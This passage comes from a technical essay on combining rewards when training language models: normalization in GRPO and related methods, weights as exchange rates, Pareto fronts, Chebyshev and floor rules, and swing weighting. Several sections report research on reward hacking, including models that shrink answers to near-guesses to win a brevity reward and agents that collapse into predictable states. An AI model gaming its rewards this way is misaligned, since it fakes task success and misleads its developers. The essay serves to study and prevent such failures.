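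No single weighted sum of the raw rewards fits both rates, and training can produce a dominated policy. Suppose the model can gain 2 helpfulness points on either prompt by losing 0.1 harmlessness points on the drug question or 0.01 on the recipe. At the rates above, the first loss is worth 1 helpfulness point and the second is worth 4, so training favors the more dangerous drug answer but not the more helpful recipe. If the prompts are equally common, reversing both choices would give the same average helpfulness and more harmlessness, so the trained policy is dominated.

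The effective weight also changes during training. For a pass-or-fail reward that a share $p$ of responses earn, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This falls from 0.5 when half the responses pass to about 0.1 when 99% do, so dividing the reward by it raises the effective weight about fivefold.

Rownak and colleagues prove that if the largest standard deviation in a group is $\kappa$ times the smallest, each effective weight, after rescaling so the weights sum to 1, lies within a factor of $\kappa$ of the stated weight. For the recipe, $\kappa$ is 400, so the limit still allows a 400-fold distortion. Because the costs in their truck controller already share a scale, they follow GRPO in summing the rewards before standardizing, which keeps the stated weights. Standardizing each reward preserves its relative influence on training but changes the exchange rate between rewards, while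 standardizing the total does the reverse. The right order therefore depends on whether the weights were supposed to express relative influence or an exchange rate.

GRPO's shared divisor also varies between prompts, so some prompts count more than others, even though the exchange rate within each group stays fixed. For a single pass-or-fail reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes an arcsine function of the success rate. A small improvement at a success rate of 1% therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. To optimize one weighted sum throughout, a developer could divide each reward by a fixed constant and skip the division within groups.

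### Noise in groups with little variation

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies meaningless differences. When every response in a group is a refusal, standardization turns differences in phrasing into a signal as strong as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the mean squared error of the training update for a prompt when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound if the noise in the rewards stays the same.

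*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training language models to recommend products, where the reward for a recommendation can be the share of people who named that item. If one person in 40 named an item and nobody named the others in the group, that single vote can produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice. The researchers describe this 40-fold magnification as a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another trained normally once they controlled the length of the lists.

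### Tests of the two orders of division

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on which order works better. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a speech synthesis paper, supports standardizing each reward. In its ablation, the reward with the higher standard deviation had more influence on training, and normalization gave more precise control over each reward's contribution.

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for GDPO in mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with equal weights on accuracy and length. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after GRPO on the summed rewards, and 13.4% after GDPO, although nearly all of the GDPO-trained model's answers met the length limit. Standardizing each reward without GDPO's batch step gave 38.8%, so separate standardization alone cannot explain the drop. On tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter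 model, GDPO did slightly better than summed-reward GRPO, and the version without the batch step did much worse than either.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, multiplies each standardized reward by its standard deviation as well as its weight. They describe this as giving more weight to objectives with a stronger learning signal. The multiplication cancels the earlier division:

$$A_j^{\mathrm{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i\,\dfrac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{s_i}}{\sum_i w_i s_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i)}{\sum_i w_i s_i}.$$

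The numerator is the same as GRPO's, so the stated weights again apply to the raw rewards. Only the shared divisor is new. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy on the mathematics test, with 99.9% of answers within the limit.

Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps GRPO's numerator but replaces its divisor with one based on the correlations between rewards. In their coding tests, GRPO and GDPO differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average accuracy at three model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the fourth. CorrGRPO beat both at every size. Since neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO changes the exchange rate within a group, these gains probably come from the size of the updates. Some of the gains that other papers attribute to balanced rewards may also come from update size.

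The most negative report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), is a practitioner's account of training failures. It logs four attempts to normalize several rewards separately, none of which beat a baseline that used a single combined reward. One attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four are weak evidence against the method. The practical advice is to grant secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

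### Groups in which the weight cancels

With GRPO, a small weight can lose all effect on some prompts. Suppose every response in a group fails the main task, so that only a secondary reward $r$ with weight $w$ varies. The advantage is

$$\frac{w r_j - w\bar r}{w s} = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s},$$

and the weight has cancelled. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that normalization can make training collapse even when a secondary reward has a small coefficient. Wang trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points, and the models also received a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The advantages reached similar sizes in all three runs, and all three collapsed,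 with final success rates of 1% or less. The models had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of a model trained without the prediction reward.

Standardizing each reward separately avoids this cancellation because the weight multiplies the reward after the division. A weight of 0.01 then keeps the secondary reward's contribution small on every prompt, although much of that contribution can still be noise.

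### Difficulty and weight

Even when normalization preserves the weights, changing them may not change the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on length at four values. They then replaced the length reward with a conditioned version, which a response earns only if it is both short enough and correct. The table gives the share of AIME answers over the length limit, which was 85.6% before training.

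| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Cutting the weight on the ordinary length reward from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly mattered. Only 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then the model kept almost all of its answers short. Weights of 1 for correctness and 0.25 for length are equivalent to 0.8 and 0.2, which looks like a strong preference for correctness.

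Liu and colleagues say this happens because any model can learn to stop early, while solving more competition problems is hard. In a similar run with the smaller DeepSeek model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, and correctness fell at first.

Standardization may add to the problem. Suppose eight of 16 responses in a group are correct, and only one, a correct one, is too long. That response's standardized correctness reward is 1, but its standardized length reward is −3.87 because length failures are rare in the group. Under GDPO, its advantage before the batch step is −0.94 at a length weight of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.25, so training discourages the response until the weight falls to about 0.25. Under GRPO, the same calculation puts that threshold at about 0.53, yet the measured rates barely moved until the weight reached 0.25, so standardization can be only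 part of the explanation.

If shortening answers barely lowers accuracy, the same policy can be the best choice over a wide range of weights, just as exchange rates of 5 and 20 both selected response B. Changing a weight could then have little effect even if the weights were working properly. But a different tradeoff was available here. With the conditioned reward at a weight of 1.0, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy with 12.3% of answers over the limit. With the ordinary reward, no weight in the sweep took its accuracy above 54.7%.

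Liu and colleagues say that conditioning also made the weights more predictable. The table supports this for GRPO, whose rate of overlong answers rises steadily as the weight falls. GDPO's rate jumps when the weight drops from 1.0 to 0.75 and then stays nearly flat, although on MATH, an easier benchmark, it rises steadily from 1.4% to 5.1%.

Normalization can define what a weight means without ensuring that the model learns the balance the weight describes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two rewards that need no rescaling, since each is 0 or 1. One is for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the other is for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The score is how often at least one of four attempts is correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.4% when trained on correctness alone, 22.0% when trained with GRPO on an equal sum of the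 two rewards, and 21.7% with MO-GRPO. With either method, training on both rewards produced answers averaging nine tokens, little more than a guess in the required format.

A 0.9 weight on correctness did no better, at 21.3%. In a second test, the secondary reward went to any negative answer, though a negative answer is wrong for about 95% of the problems. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving problems and scored 61.6%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and scored 4.0%. The rewards and their scales were also identical, so only the model differed.

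Li and colleagues' remedy also makes the secondary reward conditional on correctness. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% in the brevity test, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Conditioning needs one objective that clearly comes first. Correctness comes first in mathematics, but there may be no clear priority between helpfulness and harmlessness. Conditioning also changes what the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.25 on the conditioned length reward is a preference for short answers among correct ones, so we cannot compare it with a weight of 0.25 on an unconditioned length reward.

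## Tradeoffs that no set of linear weights can select

The reward scale determines which tradeoff a given weight vector selects. But there may be tradeoffs that no weight vector can select on any scale.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in full, give a partial answer or refuse, and its rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are each normalized to run from 0 to 1. The full answer scores (1, 0) and the refusal (0, 1). The partial answer leaves out the dangerous details and much of the useful content, and scores (0.4, 0.4). It is Pareto-optimal among the three, because the full answer is less harmless and the refusal is less helpful.

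The partial answer's weighted sum is 0.4 for any weights that sum to 1. The full answer's weighted sum is $w_1$ and the refusal's is $w_2$. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the partial answer never wins. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this, because it only replaces $w_1$ and $w_2$ with effective weights. The larger effective weight is at least half of their sum, and the partial answer gets only 0.4 of that sum.

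On a chart, responses with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outward until it touches the last available point. The partial answer lies in a dent in the front, behind the line joining the other two responses, so the sliding line always touches one of those two last. A point that maximizes some weighted sum is called supported. Response B from the earlier example is supported because (0.7, 0.7) lies beyond the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

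### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced tradeoffs

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines both this problem and the fact that evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced points, even on a convex front.

Suppose the front is an outward-bulging quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so every point on it is supported. Each weight vector selects the point where the front's tangent is perpendicular to that vector. If we raise the harmlessness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the gaps between neighboring points are about 1.8 times as long in the middle of the curve as at its ends. If we first multiply helpfulness by 10, the steps from 0 to 0.9 cover only 47% of the curve, and the last step skips the other 53%. The reward scale causes this gap, but a reader might conclude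 that the model cannot produce anything in between.

Alfaris's MIT engineering lecture *Multiobjective Optimization (II)* compares methods on a test problem whose front has no dents. With 17 points each, the variance in the gaps between points was over 1,000 times as large for the weighted sum as for normal-boundary intersection, which Das and Dennis published in 1998. Their method draws a line between the best solutions for each objective, marks evenly spaced points on it, and searches outward from each mark. Das and Dennis prove that it does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives. It can also reach points in a dent, which a weighted sum cannot do however finely its weights are spaced, but it sometimes returns dominated points that have to be filtered out.

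### How randomizing fills a dent

Papers on language models often cite non-convex regions of the Pareto front as a reason to abandon linear weights. In the example, however, a policy that flips a coin between the full answer and the refusal has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate those of the partial answer. The partial answer is Pareto-optimal only among policies that always give the same response.

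The same construction works for any two policies. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow policy $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and policy $\pi'$ otherwise. Then for every objective

$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi').$$

Every point on the line between two attainable points is therefore attainable too, which means the attainable set is convex. A single model can reach these points without an explicit coin flip. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) constructs a policy that averages the two policies' probabilities for the next action, weighted by $\lambda$ and by how likely each policy was to have produced the history so far. For a language model, the history is the text already written, which the model can read.

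When the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point is supported. No attainable point is better than a Pareto-optimal point on every objective, so the region above and to the right of that point does not overlap the attainable set. Both regions are convex, so a straight line can separate them, and the slope of that line gives the weights that select the corresponding policy.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) shows that the attainable set is convex when policies can randomize. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, so positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Grand-Clément proves the same result, provided each action has the same consequences whichever objective we score. Helpfulness and harmlessness meet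 this condition because both reward models score the same text.

So the frequent claim that linear weights miss parts of the front is false for expected rewards over all stochastic policies.

### Where dents can remain

Qiu and colleagues point out that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic. A language model that always picks the most likely next token is deterministic because it gives one fixed response to each prompt. But it can answer half of a set of similar prompts in full and refuse the other half, which also averages (0.5, 0.5). With thousands of prompts, the remaining dents in the Pareto front are likely to be tiny.

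Restricting the family of networks can also cause dents, because the theorem applies to the full set of policies and a network of a given size can represent only some of them. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to justify linear weights. But they generate all their policies from a ten-dimensional subspace of one network's parameters, and the theorem does not guarantee convexity for such a family. A developer who finds a dent can fill it by deploying two networks and choosing between them at random.

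A non-convex attainable set can have a front with no unsupported points. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the policies cannot remember earlier steps, and the attainable set is a curve. The set is not convex because it does not contain the straight line between the curve's ends. But the curve bulges outward, so every point on it still maximizes some weighted sum.

The exception that matters most to users is a measure that is not an average. A user who reads a single response from the coin flip gets either a dangerous answer or a refusal, not the average of (0.5, 0.5). If a developer measures harmlessness by the worst score among all the responses a policy might give, the coin flip scores (0.5, 0). It then no longer dominates the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4), yet no weights on these two measures select the partial answer.

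Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, study a related goal, the expected value of a nonlinear function of the rewards. If that function is the lower of a response's two scores, the partial answer gets 0.4 and the coin flip gets 0. A developer can train for this goal by using the lower score as the reward, but no weighting of the two original rewards is equivalent.

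### Flat faces

Once the policy can randomize, the front in the example is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At equal weights, every mixture of the full answer and the refusal has a weighted total of 0.5. At a helpfulness weight of 0.51, always giving the full answer scores highest, and at 0.49, always refusing does. A policy that answers 70% of the time is therefore supported, but no weight vector makes it the only optimum.

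Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and they consider it a drawback of linear weights because the user can't control which mixture the system returns. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the general shape of the front when the number of states is finite. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and each edge consists of mixtures of two policies that differ in a single state. If the policies at the two ends of an edge for a language model likewise differ only in their response to one prompt among many, the edge is very short, and the front looks like a smooth curve. A long flat face would require many prompts whose responses switch at the same exchange rate between objectives.

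A KL penalty removes the tie because the penalized objective has exactly one best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Helpfulness weight | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
| 0.55 | 62.9% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.60 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Changing the weights now shifts the policy gradually instead of making it jump, but with rewards ten times as large, the policy would jump almost as sharply as before.

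When two responses have equal weighted totals, the penalty keeps their relative frequency the same as in the reference policy. If that policy refuses three times as often as it answers in full, equal weights preserve the three-to-one ratio at any $\beta$. No weights can favor the partial answer over both alternatives, because one of them always has a higher total and so becomes more frequent relative to it. A user can get partial answers most of the time only if the reference policy already favors them or the developer uses a different rule.

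### Experiments with other methods

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested linear weights on a task whose front curves inward between its two ends. A submarine searches for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The front has ten solutions, one for each treasure. Shah and Jeewa trained a standard learning algorithm at eleven weight settings, first with a weighted sum and then with Chebyshev scalarization, the shortfall rule that Panacea also offers (spelled "Tchebycheff"). They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and tracks many non-dominated options in a single run.

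| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. It differed by only about 3% between a method that found two solutions and one that found nine, so hypervolume can be high even when the front contains very few solutions.

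The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures, as expected from the geometry. But the count of ten includes only policies that follow a single route, not those that choose randomly between routes. One of the extra solutions found by the Chebyshev method collects a treasure worth 1.96 with a time penalty of 4.10. A submarine that chose randomly between the nearest and farthest treasures, with the same average time penalty, would collect about 8.1 on average. The two weighted-sum solutions are therefore enough for a user who cares about averages, but the other routes may be worth having for someone who can send the submarine only once.

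In a second task with three objectives and an unknown Pareto front, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. It found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71.4, while Chebyshev found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. Pareto Q-learning could not run on this task because its tables would have been too large.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that, for language models, fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts. It adds that the randomness of generated text makes the relation between a model's parameters and its objectives highly non-convex. Such a relation can make training difficult, but the convexity theorem is about the set of attainable expected rewards, and randomness makes that set convex.

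Their main method changes the weights during training, raising an objective's weight when its gradient, the direction in which training would improve it, is large and also helps the other objectives. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. For each training algorithm, the table compares this method with the most accurate of three fixed weightings. The figures are averages over the checkpoints on each front.

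| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Dynamic | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Dynamic | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 83.0% | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Dynamic | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

These improvements are useful, but dents in the front cannot explain them. Whether or not the attainable set is convex, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is never dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. Dynamic weighting dominates the fixed-weight runs on average in the first two comparisons, so those runs probably had not reached the best policies for their weights. A method that reached into a dent would instead find new points between the fixed-weight ones. The comparison is not exact,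 since the training reward for conciseness was 0 or 1 and the table reports length.

Lu and colleagues also report that their methods gained little on two other models, in which shorter answers lowered accuracy. A dent in the Pareto front would matter most when objectives really conflict, so this too suggests that the gains came from better training.

Their second method keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the front. A common factor does not change the exchange rate between objectives. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it does in its standard form, the factor cancels. Any difference from the fixed-weight baseline would then be due to chance, including a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting.

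Work on simulated robots also suggests that training is the bottleneck. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that adding the objectives together early cancelled 60–65% of the training signal, because the objectives often conflict. Their method processes each objective separately and applies the weights last. It still uses linear weights, but it found broader fronts than earlier methods. It also normalizes each objective's signal, so its weights do not apply to the raw rewards.

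### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so it can select tradeoffs on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. In the example, with (1, 1) as the ideal point, the shortfalls are (0, 1) for the full answer, (0.6, 0.6) for the partial answer and (1, 0) for the refusal. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rule selects the partial answer, which no weighted sum can do.

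The Chebyshev rule also gives control on a flat face. Suppose the policy can mix the full answer and the refusal, and the user puts 0.8 on harmlessness. Under this rule the policy refuses 80% of the time, because the weighted shortfalls are equal there and any other mixture makes one of them larger. A weighted sum with the same weights would make it refuse every time. The 0.8 sets an exchange rate in a weighted sum, but under Chebyshev it sets the ratio between the two shortfalls, so helpfulness falls four times as far short of its ideal as harmlessness does.

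As with Panacea, the result depends on the reward scales. If we multiply helpfulness by 10, the full answer wins at equal weights. The conversion rule for weighted sums also works here, so weights of (1/11, 10/11) make the partial answer win again. A paper that uses Chebyshev weights must therefore state its reward scales and its ideal point.

Qiu and colleagues prove that Chebyshev scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even among deterministic policies. But it can also return a policy that matches another on one objective and is worse on the other. Grand-Clément shows this for the related max-min rule, under which policies with expected rewards of (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie even though the second is better. A careful implementation therefore needs a tie-breaker.

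The rule is also harder to train with. Standard reinforcement learning relies on adding up rewards over steps, and Shu and colleagues explain that nonlinear rules make this invalid. Shah and Jeewa's version applied the rule to the estimates for each action, which does not guarantee the best policy overall and may be why it missed seven solutions. For policies that can randomize, Qiu and colleagues instead turn the problem into a series of weighted sums, repeatedly shifting weight toward the objective with the largest weighted shortfall.

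### Floors on the secondary objectives

A developer can also maximize one objective and set a minimum for each of the others. With a harmlessness floor of 0.4, the partial answer is the most helpful single response that qualifies. If the policy can mix responses, it does better by answering in full 60% of the time and refusing the other 40%, which gives (0.6, 0.4). Under a weighted sum, that mixture can at best tie with many others for the highest score.

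Floors depend on scale differently from weights. The table shows which of the three fixed responses each rule selects after one reward changes.

| Rule | Normalized | Helpfulness × 10 | Harmlessness ÷ 2 | Harmlessness + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Full answer or refusal | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer or refusal |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | Partial answer | Full answer | Full answer | Partial answer |
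| Harmlessness of at least 0.4 | Partial answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Full answer |

Rescaling helpfulness doesn't affect the floor rule, because the rule only ranks the qualifying responses by helpfulness. Rescaling would matter with a KL penalty, because larger helpfulness rewards would outweigh the penalty. The scale and zero point of harmlessness always matter. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't affect the other two rules, but it lets the full answer meet the floor. A floor on a raw reward therefore needs more documentation than a weight on the same reward.

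MOPO, a method presented at ICML in 2026 and unrelated to MPO, avoids raw rewards. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object that weights are hard to interpret and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. They instead set floors on the probability of winning a comparison. A harmlessness floor of 0.6 means the policy's response must, on average, have at least a 60% chance of being preferred on harmlessness to one from a fixed comparison policy. Multiplying a reward model's scores by 100 would not change which response wins.

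The comparison policy becomes part of the unit instead, so a 60% win rate is easier to reach against a careless model than a careful one. Win rates also depend on rater noise. In the earlier example, the same improvement in quality won 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and only 70% on harmlessness, so equal win-rate floors can require unequal improvements in quality.

Inside the algorithm, MOPO converts the floors back into weights. Its optimal policy has the same form as the one for a weighted sum with a KL penalty:

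$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\big[p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)\big]\Big).$$

Here $p$ and $q_k$ are the response's win probabilities on the primary and secondary objectives, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ while objective $k$ is below its floor and lowers it when the objective is above its floor. The user sets the floors, and the algorithm finds the exchange rates $\lambda_k$ that meet them.

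Agnihotri and colleagues motivate MOPO with two artificial problems in which a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and they report that training on a single weighted sum misses large parts of the front. In the first problem, the rewards depend on $y$ through $\sqrt{y} - y$ and $-y^2$. Both curves bend downward, so some weighting selects each tradeoff on the front, and the gaps come from trying only one. In the second, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, where $x$ is the prompt. Both bend upward as $y$ changes, so every weighted sum is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, and fixed weights cannot select any response in between. However, choosing randomly between the two extremes does better on average than the responses in between.

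MOPO's advantage on language models is modest. With the small model phi-1.5, it reached normalized rewards of 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, compared with 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM, a method that takes user weights. These differences are within one standard deviation. With three objectives and a larger model, MOPO did better than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humor (0.22 against 0.17) but worse on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23), so neither dominates the other.

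Agnihotri and colleagues note that suitable thresholds are unknown in practice, so the version of MOPO that trains these models regularly resets each floor to a set fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. A user can choose the fraction, but the final floor also depends on how training went.

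## Asking people for weights: importance ratings and ranges

Every rule for combining rewards needs someone, usually a developer or a user, to supply numbers that express how much each objective matters. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, have collected such numbers since at least the 1970s. They also multiply scores by weights and add the results, so they faced the scale problem long before anyone used preference weights to align language models.

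### Why importance alone is not enough

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. This person would still turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish markka (about two dollars at the time) more if it were otherwise worse. Salary can matter most to someone in general but hardly matter in a choice between jobs that pay almost the same.

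"How important is harmlessness compared with helpfulness?" has no definite answer because it doesn't specify the range of either. A person may care far more about avoiding a dangerous answer than about getting a useful one, but far less about adding a third warning to an answer that is already safe. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the importance question "inadequately defined". Liu and colleagues define weights as "relative importance" in *Preference Orchestrator*, which leaves out the range that Parnell and Trainor consider essential.

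*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) shows how the range determines the weight. Suppose a renter values $20 off the rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. An analyst scores each objective from 0 for its worst level to 100 for its best. If rents span $200 and distances span 20 miles, $20 is worth 10 points and 10 miles is worth 50, so rent needs five times the weight of distance. If distances span only 10 miles, those 10 miles are worth 100 points, so rent needs ten times the weight, even though the renter's preferences haven't changed.

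In general, let $k_i$ be the value to someone of one raw point on objective $i$, and let $R_i$ be the objective's range from worst to best. If every point in the range is worth the same, the correct weight on the rescaled objective is

$$w_i = \frac{k_i R_i}{\sum_j k_j R_j}.$$

A wider range therefore needs a larger weight. Decision analysts call this the range sensitivity principle. It is the effective-weight rule in reverse: when a reward is divided by its range, each raw point counts for less as the range widens, so the weight has to grow with the range to keep the exchange rate the same.

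### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements from the worst level to the best on each objective, so the question includes the range. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to remove a bathroom stain. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example.

| | Harmlessness at its worst (0) | Harmlessness at its best (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at its worst (0) | Suggests mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, and doesn't explain how to treat the stain | Says to use a household cleaner and follow the label |
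| Helpfulness at its best (10) | Gives a full method that removes the stain, but one step mixes bleach with ammonia | Gives a full method that removes the stain with safe products |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the response at the top left, which is worst on both objectives.
2. Ask which single improvement the person would make first, moving right to the safe but vague answer or down to the detailed but dangerous one. Suppose the person chooses the safe answer. Harmlessness then gets 100 points.
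3. Ask how much the other improvement is worth compared with those 100 points. Suppose the person says 25.
4. Divide both numbers by their total, 125, which gives weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness.

These weights apply to rewards that the developer has divided by their ranges. In raw points, one harmlessness point is worth $(0.8/1)/(0.2/10) = 40$ helpfulness points.

Suppose instead that the worst answer only forgets to suggest opening a window, so harmlessness runs from 0.9 to 1. If each raw point is still worth the same, the harmlessness improvement is worth 10 points instead of 100, while the helpfulness improvement is still worth 25. The weights become 0.29 for harmlessness and 0.71 for helpfulness, and the exchange rate is still 40. A person who kept the harmlessness weight at 0.8 would raise the rate to 400, ten times what they meant.

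With more objectives, the person ranks all the improvements and rates each one against the most valuable. Analysts still work this way. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) collected swing weights in individual interviews with 11 stakeholders. For larger groups, Parnell and Trainor place every objective in a grid, with importance to the decision along the top and size of range down the side. Each objective must have a higher weight than any objective that is less important and has a smaller range, and the grid records why.

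### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question asks when two options are equally good. The analyst might compare the safe but vague answer, which scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, with an answer that scores 10 on helpfulness and less than 1 on harmlessness. The person adjusts the second answer's harmlessness score until neither answer is better. If they settle on 0.75, they have given up 0.25 harmlessness points for 10 helpfulness points, which is again an exchange rate of 40.

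The person never has to judge importance, and the answer does not depend on where the ranges end, but the question itself is difficult. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe such comparisons as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic. A harmlessness score of 0.75 means nothing to a user, so a developer would have to show real responses at several scores and let the user pick. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) identifies 12 important mistakes people often make with such judgments and suggests how to avoid them.

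### Experiments on range sensitivity

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust importance weights when an attribute's range changes. They asked 24 psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant. They then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, such as break-ins per year, and asked for new weights. They explained in the instructions that a weight should reflect the range.

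Twenty students followed the instructions well enough for their data to be usable, giving 40 new weights. Only 19 of these moved in the right direction or correctly stayed the same, and only one was exactly right. Most of the required changes were small, so random variation in the students' answers could have hidden some real adjustment.

A second experiment used a much larger change. Students learned that the experimenter considered gas mileage twice as important as a car's weight when cars got between 10 and 30 miles per gallon. An invention then doubled every car's mileage, so the range became 20 to 60. The correct answer was to raise the importance ratio from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 said the importance weights should not change and five gave the correct answer. The researchers told another 35 students that the importance weights should change, but 14 of the 21 usable answers changed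 them in the wrong direction, possibly because the instructions were confusing.

In the first experiment, the wrong weights changed which option was best in only three of the 40 cases. This is less reassuring for language models. With five apartments, a weight can be quite wrong without changing which one ranks first, but a model answers thousands of prompts, and at almost any weight, some of them will have two responses that score nearly the same.

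Later work measured how far people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared a regression procedure with asking people directly for the ratios between weights. People adjusted too little with both, though the error was smaller with regression. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that compared direct importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions. Direct ratings did not change with the range, while swing and trade-off weights changed less than they should have.

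Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists eight studies of the question and gives values of von Nitzsch and Weber's range sensitivity index for three of them. For a weight $w$, let $o = w/(1-w)$ be its ratio to all the other weights together. The index is

$$\frac{o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{ideal}} - o_{\text{old}}},$$

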